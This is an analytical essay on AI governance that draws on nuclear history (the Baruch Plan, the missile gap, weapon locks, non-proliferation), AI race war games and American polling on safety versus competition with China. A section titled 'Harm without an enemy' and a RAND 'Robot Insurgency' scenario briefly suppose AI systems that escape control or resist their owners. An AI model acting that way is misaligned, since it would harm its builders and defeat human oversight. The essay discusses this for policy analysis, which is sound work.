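In 1945 American officials had to decide whether the atomic bomb was an advantage to protect or a danger that countries would have to control together, and many thought it was both. People on all sides of the AI debate now draw on that history. The US-China Commission asked Congress for a new Manhattan Project for AI, while many supporters of a slowdown cite arms control as a model.

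### A threat to the nation or to humanity

In the 1990s, the political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed a theory of how such a choice of framing works. In the process they called securitisation, an influential speaker says that something threatens a group's survival. If the audience agrees, measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency spending or war, start to seem legitimate. This can happen whether or not the threat is real. The group is usually a nation. When it is larger, such as all of humanity, Buzan and Wæver called the process macrosecuritisation.

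A secret crash programme seems reasonable if AI threatens the nation, while letting foreign inspectors into the country's laboratories seems reasonable if it threatens humanity. Nathan Sears studied attempts to present dangers as threats to humanity and argued that such attempts tend to fail when the great powers disagree and put their own security first.

Matthew Rendall builds on Sears in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) to explain how countries adopt a dangerous technology and then cannot give it up. He summarises his answer in a forum post, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. When scientists invented nuclear weapons, people disagreed about whether the weapons threatened everyone. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people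 recognised the danger, countries had come to rely on the weapons.

Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer while making the next one much worse. Suppose deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. The chance of a failure is about 4 percent over a president's four-year term, but 63 percent over a century. Each government can leave the problem to its successor, and most of the expected harm falls on people who are not yet born.

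Rendall thinks AI could become locked in the same way. Rendall borrows an image from the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, but the top rung kills everyone and nobody knows where it is. Many people think humanity faces the danger of superintelligence only once, because a well-aligned system would end that danger. Rendall doubts this because alignment may be a long series of partial successes and a system might not stay aligned.

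### The Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans

In early 1946 Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal led a committee on controlling atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough. They proposed a United Nations authority that would control the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself, while countries ran civilian power plants. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries so that none would have a large advantage if the system collapsed.

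Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made the committee's proposal tougher. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a rival plan a few days later. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, set out the terms of all three:

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
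|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A UN authority runs all mining, refining and dangerous work | The authority runs only dangerous work; private companies mine and refine | Countries promise not to make or use bombs |
| First steps | Countries reveal their facilities in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end | Handed over at the end | Gone at the start |
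| Violations | Openness gives others warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country punishes its own violators; the veto remains |

Baruch told the delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His speech presented the bomb as a danger to everyone, but the order of steps in his plan protected the American lead. After the survey, American officials would have known far more about Soviet uranium and could have abandoned the plan having revealed little. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

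The Americans insisted on this order because they had sent most of their wartime army home and were counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. If they destroyed their bombs first and the Soviet Union cheated, they would have no deterrent left. Neither government could propose a sequence that felt safe to both, because only the United States had the bomb.

Inspection raised a similar problem. Inspectors thorough enough to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have learned where to aim an attack on the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

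Baruch put much of his effort into trying to abolish the Security Council veto, which probably mattered little. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by going to war, whatever the Council decided. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. By then both superpowers were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

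### Lessons from the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given it up. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they had little fear of an arms race.

Zaidi and Dafoe are more surprised by how far the idea got. The United States alone had the most powerful weapon in history, and it made giving that weapon up official policy, on conditions. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the recent experience of a terrible war and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for control. Some hard-headed officials supported it too. Secretary of State James Byrnes, for instance, came to support international control after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with Soviet diplomats. But many supporters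 wanted a deal only if it required almost no sacrifice from the United States, and they lost interest when the Soviet Union refused.

These events suggest that a shock could turn an AI treaty that looks naive today into official policy, but that its supporters might have only months to agree on the terms. They would also need a plan that works technically. Oppenheimer's group hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily make bombs from it, but other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical. A treaty that depended on an untested way of monitoring chips could have the same weakness.

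RAND's *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on fairness. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the RAND paper concludes that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not accept an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. China has made a very similar complaint about Amodei's plan. Even fair terms may not be enough, because the evidence about Stalin suggests that the Soviet Union would have refused a more generous offer too.

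People who feared the bomb could also use international control to justify war. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot argued that the United States should threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The absolute-harm framing therefore does not always lead to peaceful policies. Proposals to bomb data centres to prevent a catastrophe rest on similar reasoning.

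The United States never made such an attack, but this is only weak evidence that a leading AI power would leave its rival's programme alone. American planners had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and they knew little about where the Soviet facilities were. They also expected the Soviet army to respond by occupying much of Europe, and the American public did not want another war. A government with better weapons and better intelligence might decide to attack.

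### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence analysts warned that Moscow might have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted this claim, partly because of photographs from spy flights, but did not publish the evidence.

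There was no such gap. In September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, analysts cut their estimate of its launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States already had far more.

Kennedy's administration built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then expanded its arsenal enormously.

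The mistaken estimate explains only part of this. McNamara concluded within weeks of taking office in 1961 that there was no gap, but the build-up continued. Officials could not be sure what the Soviet Union would build next, and the armed forces and their allies in Congress wanted more missiles. The Air Force, which would operate most of them, had also produced some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the technology industry's lobbying about China, since the companies know more than the public and would gain from a race.

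However, American officials had underestimated the Soviet Union a decade earlier. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. He also thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. One American war plan assumed that the US nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956, but it ended in 1949. Nuclear history therefore shows that governments with poor information can badly overestimate or underestimate a rival, not that they usually exaggerate the threat. The missile gap alone is a weak reason to dismiss Chinese progress in AI.

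### Sharing safety with an enemy

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, starting with weapons it kept in allied countries. In December 1962, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis peaked, Pentagon official John McNaughton described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear it.

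This made sense even for a government that cared mainly about beating the Soviet Union. A rogue Soviet officer could have destroyed an American city, and a lock would not make Soviet missiles more accurate. The United States could become much safer while losing little in relative position.

Jeffrey Ding, whose work on adoption appeared earlier, has also studied why some American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China worked and others failed. According to Hatz's summary, much depends on how complex the technology is. A speech may be enough to pass on a simple idea, but sharing more complex technology takes far more trust because engineers from both countries have to work together and may reveal sensitive details.

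AI companies could similarly publish a simple test for dangerous behaviour without revealing much. A safety method would be harder to share if using it required detailed knowledge of how a company trains its models. A good method of controlling AI might also help a rival more than a lock on nuclear weapons did, because it could let China's army rely on AI sooner.

The superpowers also cooperated to keep other countries from getting the bomb. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, McNamara expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. The United States and the Soviet Union began serious negotiations in 1965, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By 1973, only China and, most experts believe, Israel had built weapons, of the eight. The treaty may not be the only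 reason, since some of the others might have decided against the bomb anyway. The treaty suited both framings, because it made accidents and wars less likely while preserving the superpowers' advantage over other countries.

In 1972 the two governments limited missile defences and some of their offensive missiles. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* traces the agreements to the idea that both sides are safer when neither can escape retaliation, but points out that the United States also wanted to use its weapons for coercion. Both countries went on to put several warheads on each missile. Eoin McNamara notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that several nuclear treaties have collapsed in recent years.

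In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in restraint. The treaty came 22 years after Baruch's speech. If AI systems can soon do most of the work of building their successors, governments may not have that long. Loss of control, however, would threaten governments whatever the balance of forces. If the danger is real, China and the United States already share it, but neither has a reason to make concessions until its leaders believe this.

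### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, identify approaches that are likely to fail and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In many of the works, researchers argue against simply copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, because software changes quickly and is hard to monitor. Most of the researchers also deny that competition in AI as a whole is an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses.

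The review is a better guide to how researchers use the comparison than to whether the comparison is sound. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, which tends to leave out people who think the comparison is not useful.

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. The UN authority proposed in 1946 could have taken over a few mines and factories without disrupting the rest of the economy. A similar authority for AI would have to take over data centres that banks and hospitals use every day, along with companies that expect to make enormous profits from them. It would also have to deal with shareholders and customers in many countries.

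AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Someone who stole a bomb design in 1950 still needed uranium or plutonium, while someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that nuclear-style rules could suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. Training a frontier model fits this description fairly well, but running a dangerous open-weight model on a few machines does not.

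Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, argues from this that rivals would stay close behind an AI project with equally strict security. He therefore rejects plans that leave most safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because the leader would have too little time to do it. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to use a long lead for safety work, unless AI companies can protect their secrets better than the Manhattan Project did.

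Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads also add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability would similarly stop helping. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article for AI Frontiers, add that even a primitive nuclear weapon greatly changes a country's strategic position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually. Without a point at which more capability stops helping, neither country has a natural place to stop, which makes an agreement harder to reach. But if a slightly better system improves a country's position only slightly, the country also gains less by cheating on an agreement, though this would not hold in an intelligence explosion.

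A mistaken belief in an AI gap could last longer than the belief in a missile gap did, because a rival's AI capability would be harder to measure. Photographs settled the argument about the missile gap because a launcher is large and does one job, whereas a data centre can do many. Outsiders can test the models that a rival company sells, which nobody could do with Soviet missiles, but they cannot test the ones it keeps to itself.

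### Harm without an enemy

Of the dangers Rendall and colleagues see in an AI race, only loss of control is new. A nuclear weapon in storage can explode by accident, but it does not pursue goals or resist its owners. An AI system that escaped control could harm its builder even if the builder had no rivals. Deterrence offers little help against such a system because it relies on an opponent that fears retaliation, and nobody knows whether an AI system would have anything to fear.

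This danger is also harder to demonstrate. By 1946 people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while Zaidi and Dafoe observe that AI accidents can seem theoretical or fantastic. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to doubt that a serious AI accident would lead governments to cooperate, as some people expect, because the destruction of two cities did not bring about international control. But Hiroshima also showed how useful the bomb was in war, which gave other governments a reason to want one. An AI system that turned on its own developers would give governments little reason to build another, unless officials decided that the developers had been careless.

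### How much a few cases can prove

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the attempt at international control is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the result. If Stalin had died in late 1945, for example, the next Soviet leaders might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore put more weight on how officials formed beliefs and made decisions than on the fact that the plan failed. Their evidence is also better for the United States than for the Soviet Union, because historians have written much more about American decisions.

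One case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Bitter rivals can help each other with safety, as the United States did when it shared information about nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union in 1962. The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan shows that a great danger does not always produce an agreement. We can't infer from either case how likely the United States and China are to agree about AI, and a writer can make either outcome look natural by choosing which case to cite.

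The absence of nuclear war is also only weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since the Soviet test in 1949, the chance of avoiding one for the next 77 years would have been 46 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been 93 percent. Someone who first thought the two yearly figures equally likely should now think the lower one only about twice as likely as the higher. Rendall and colleagues think governments have nonetheless come to act as if deterrence will work forever, and they fear that early success in aligning AI could make people just as complacent.

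## What war games, polls and message tests show

Researchers can't rerun 1946 with a different Soviet leader, but they can put people into an imagined AI crisis many times and watch what they do. They can also ask thousands of people which danger matters more to them, or show them different messages and compare their answers. The results are evidence about how people choose when they face both dangers, but not about how likely a catastrophe is or what China would do with a lead.

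### Racing and cheating in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams compete to build very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, describes 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team takes two policy actions per turn and decides what research to fund, and it can keep either choice secret. The most advanced systems in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys one, a dice roll typically determines whether it is safe.

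In the war games, companies nearly always raced when their research was public. They told governments that safety was vital, then cut corners near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team a chance to delay because of imminent safety concerns, and no team took it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader, as Katzke and Futerman fear would happen in a real race. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Some players did pause earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced systems, and those games often ended better.

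Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one would not. This can happen even if most players comply. If each of four parties independently had an 80 percent chance of complying, at least one would cheat 59 percent of the time.

The rules explain some of these results. Each team had its own victory conditions, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when there was no later turn in which a team could benefit from having delayed. The designers also set up the game so that companies would get ahead of any government that did not act early. They made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, though they later found that the faster pace was the more accurate forecast.

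In 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. So people who knew the dangers well still raced. Competitive pressure may be stronger than good intentions, or the players may have tried to win because they were playing a game. Researchers could investigate this by randomly assigning groups to versions with and without national victory conditions.

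In the war games, people playing China's government usually gave priority to safe systems and took safety at least as seriously as people playing the American government, which bears on the safer-leader argument. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that let Western countries keep their autonomy. But most players were American or European, and none of the in-person games took place in China, so the result shows how these players imagine Chinese leaders. The facilitators also doubt that players who are confident in a role portray it accurately.

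Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly say that events happened "often" or "usually", so we can't calculate how frequently players raced or cooperated. The facilitators filled in report forms for only 17 of the games. They also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they warn that this may cause bias.

### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players advise the American president on what to do during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

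Players gave different advice on the same scenario. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Factual beliefs mattered too, since players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. One would expect both patterns from the race models. The players also argued about whether China's timetable was realistic, but the scenario assumed that China had decided to race, which is one of the most disputed points in the real debate.

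In RAND's other scenarios, players face a different danger and ask for different things. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, an attack by rogue AI, players wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan prepared before the crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The Viral Uplift scenario concerns the spread of dangerous biological capabilities, and the proposals in the report on it include monitoring proliferation and watching for outbreaks (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). Whoever writes a scenario largely determines which framing the players will use.

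According to RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, its staff have run hundreds of these simulations, so the published reports cover a small share. Rich Girven of RAND writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness" and describes the sessions as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty.

### Most Americans want both a lead and safety rules

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, surveyed a representative sample of American adults. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development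 with fewer rules. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 percent wanted both the lead and the rules.

The 80 percent did not necessarily fear a catastrophe. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind, so someone worried only about hackers stealing bank details could have given the same answer. Fear of foreign governments was also common. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, a companion article by Vigers and Lall, reports that 87 percent thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI for attacks.

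Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 77 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 considered it at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, close to Gallup's figure. Interest in leadership can look much lower in Pew's survey because only 43 percent considered it extremely or very important, while 34 percent considered it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the two strongest answers (54 percent to 34 percent), and people aged 65 or over were more likely to do so than those under 30 (56 percent to 26 percent).

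Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI and 12 percent thought the United States was, although the strongest public models are American. Many people who want their country to lead may therefore want it to catch up, whereas officials in Washington mostly talk about protecting a lead.

In a September 2026 poll about government priorities, about 8 in 10 adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents could call every priority important, so the poll measures how much they care about each aim but not which they would give up.

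### Polls on a slowdown

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls from 2026. None of their questions mentions China.

| Poll | Sample | Answer in favour of going slower | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow development | 55% |
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
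| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 77% |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, and the 22-point gap between their results is far larger than their margins of error. Quinnipiac's question specified powerful systems, gave a reason for slowing down and implied that the slowdown would end. CBS asked only what companies should do about the speed of research and development. Support for a slowdown seems to depend heavily on whether the question gives a reason for it.

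Support for a policy also depends on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 63 percent preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent preferred the ban. Campaigners could accurately quote either figure as public support for a ban, but neither would be much use without the other.

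The institute calls partisan differences negligible, which is true for some of its statements. Eighty-four percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. But respondents could agree with that statement without giving anything up. When CBS asked about slowing or stopping companies now, 68 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans were in favour.

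### When the question mentions China

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025). In a Fox poll a month later that did not mention China, the share favouring caution was about 20 points lower. This gap doesn't show that mentioning China makes people more cautious, because the January poll also included the option that the pace was about right, which 33 percent chose. If about two thirds of people with that view chose careful development in December, that would explain the difference.

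Fox also didn't tell respondents that caution might lose the country its lead. The polling firm Change Research did mention this risk when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority still wanted stricter rules, and that more Republicans supported them than opposed them. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports a similar result from March 2025, when 62 percent of voters chose strict rules even if they slowed innovation, and 20 percent chose fewer rules for the sake of innovation and competitiveness. A majority in the 2025 survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

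In a Politico poll of September 2026, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

Across these polls, Americans mostly choose caution when China appears in the question, but support for caution looks weaker when the wording makes explicit that the US might fall behind. The polls don't show why people chose as they did. Someone who prefers strict rules to a lead may think a Chinese lead would do little harm, or may think it would be terrible but that a catastrophe is more likely. Others may not believe that rules would make the US lose its lead. These beliefs are different inputs in the race models, and only the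 first, that a Chinese lead would do little harm, has much to do with enmity.

Sponsors can also influence results through their choice of question. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from the industry group TechNet, reports that 75 percent of 1,978 registered voters wanted a single national policy on AI development, and that 69 percent would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the race. The AI Policy Institute found that only 16 percent of its respondents would bar states from regulating AI. Half wanted states to regulate until Congress passed a law, which is compatible with wanting a single national policy. But a lobbyist could cite TechNet's poll to argue for overriding state laws, and an opponent could cite the institute's to argue against it.

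In summer 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults after giving them a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal (*Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Respondents found the argument about harm to innovation persuasive, but majorities in both parties still supported all five proposals for regulating AI domestically. Among Republicans, 75 percent also favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, as did 77 percent of Democrats. Support for regulation therefore doesn't seem to come only from people who have never heard the case against it.

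### Opinion in China and Europe

People in China also want AI regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how far people in seven countries agree that AI requires regulation. Chinese, British and American respondents agreed most strongly. Germans and Brazilians agreed a little less, and South Africans and Indians least, though support was considerable even there. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree.

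This weakens the idea that only the Western public is worried, but it is a poor guide to what Beijing will do. "Regulation" could mean censorship to one respondent and safety testing to another, and Chinese respondents were not asked whether they would let America lead for the sake of safety. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries, is closer to the subject of rivalry, but it compares support for particular military uses of AI.

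Wanting regulation is also different from trusting a government to provide it. In a 25-country survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 89 percent of adults in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22 percent in Greece. But India was one of the two countries with the least support for regulation in the seven-country study.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

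Müller and Spielkamp fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or its benefits. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, the catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout the experiments, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

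That is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, that people who start worrying about one danger stop worrying about another. It doesn't settle the complaint about legislatures, because survey respondents don't have to choose between the dangers, while a legislature has limited time to address them.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 respondents to see which made people want to act. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper, produced by the Centre for Future Generations with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, recommends campaigning on everyday concerns to build demand for regulation.

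Yet in September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People can be concerned about extinction without feeling moved to act. Campaigners who follow the paper's advice may also get a different policy from the one they want. Voters who fear for their jobs might be satisfied with retraining and wage insurance, neither of which would make a frontier model easier to control.

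Some audiences respond strongly to warnings of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent at a public talk and discussion at Harvard. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their minds most. The audience had chosen to attend, and nobody was randomly assigned to hear a different speaker, so an eloquent sceptic might have moved the same people the other way. The talk did not change the risk itself, and a warning of extinction that leaves people unmoved might still be true.

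### Does talk of a race reduce support for regulation?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read about a race with China and then measured their support for regulation. The closest evidence is a poll in which America's New Majority Project asked the same people the same question twice. At first, 19 percent preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 percent did, while 50 percent still wanted limits.

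The 14-point shift suggests that the race argument can persuade some people, at least briefly. The shift may overstate the effect, because people who are asked the same question before and after an argument can guess what answer the pollster wants. Researchers could measure the effect better by randomly giving people a passage about China, a passage about losing control of AI or no passage, then asking everyone the same question once. Repeating the question a month later would also show whether the effect lasted.

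### What people want and what governments do

The AI Policy Institute polled voters eight days after Trump signed the June 2026 order that made government testing of frontier models voluntary. They preferred required to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. In September, Trump also rejected a slowdown, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) puts approval of his handling of AI at 31 percent. Most Americans favour a ban on autonomous weapons, but the United States is one of several military powers that don't support one.

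Policy has matched public opinion in some cases. In the institute's poll, 61 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans supported export controls on adversaries, and the government has had some form of these controls since 2022. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote against a ban on state AI laws also matched the public's lack of support for overriding those laws, but Trump's later order against differing state laws did not.

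Politicians talk about an AI race to oppose regulation at home, and Abiri argues that this talk also reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. The polls suggest that it persuades voters less than it persuades the officials who use it. The officials may still be right. They may know more about Chinese capabilities than voters who think China is already ahead, or they may be repeating what companies tell them.

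Voters have also had little way to turn their views into policy. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. A politician who ignores a majority loses few votes if those voters see no better alternative or care more about something else. People's behaviour can also differ from their stated opinions. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that DeepSeek's chat program became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after the company released its model in January 2025.
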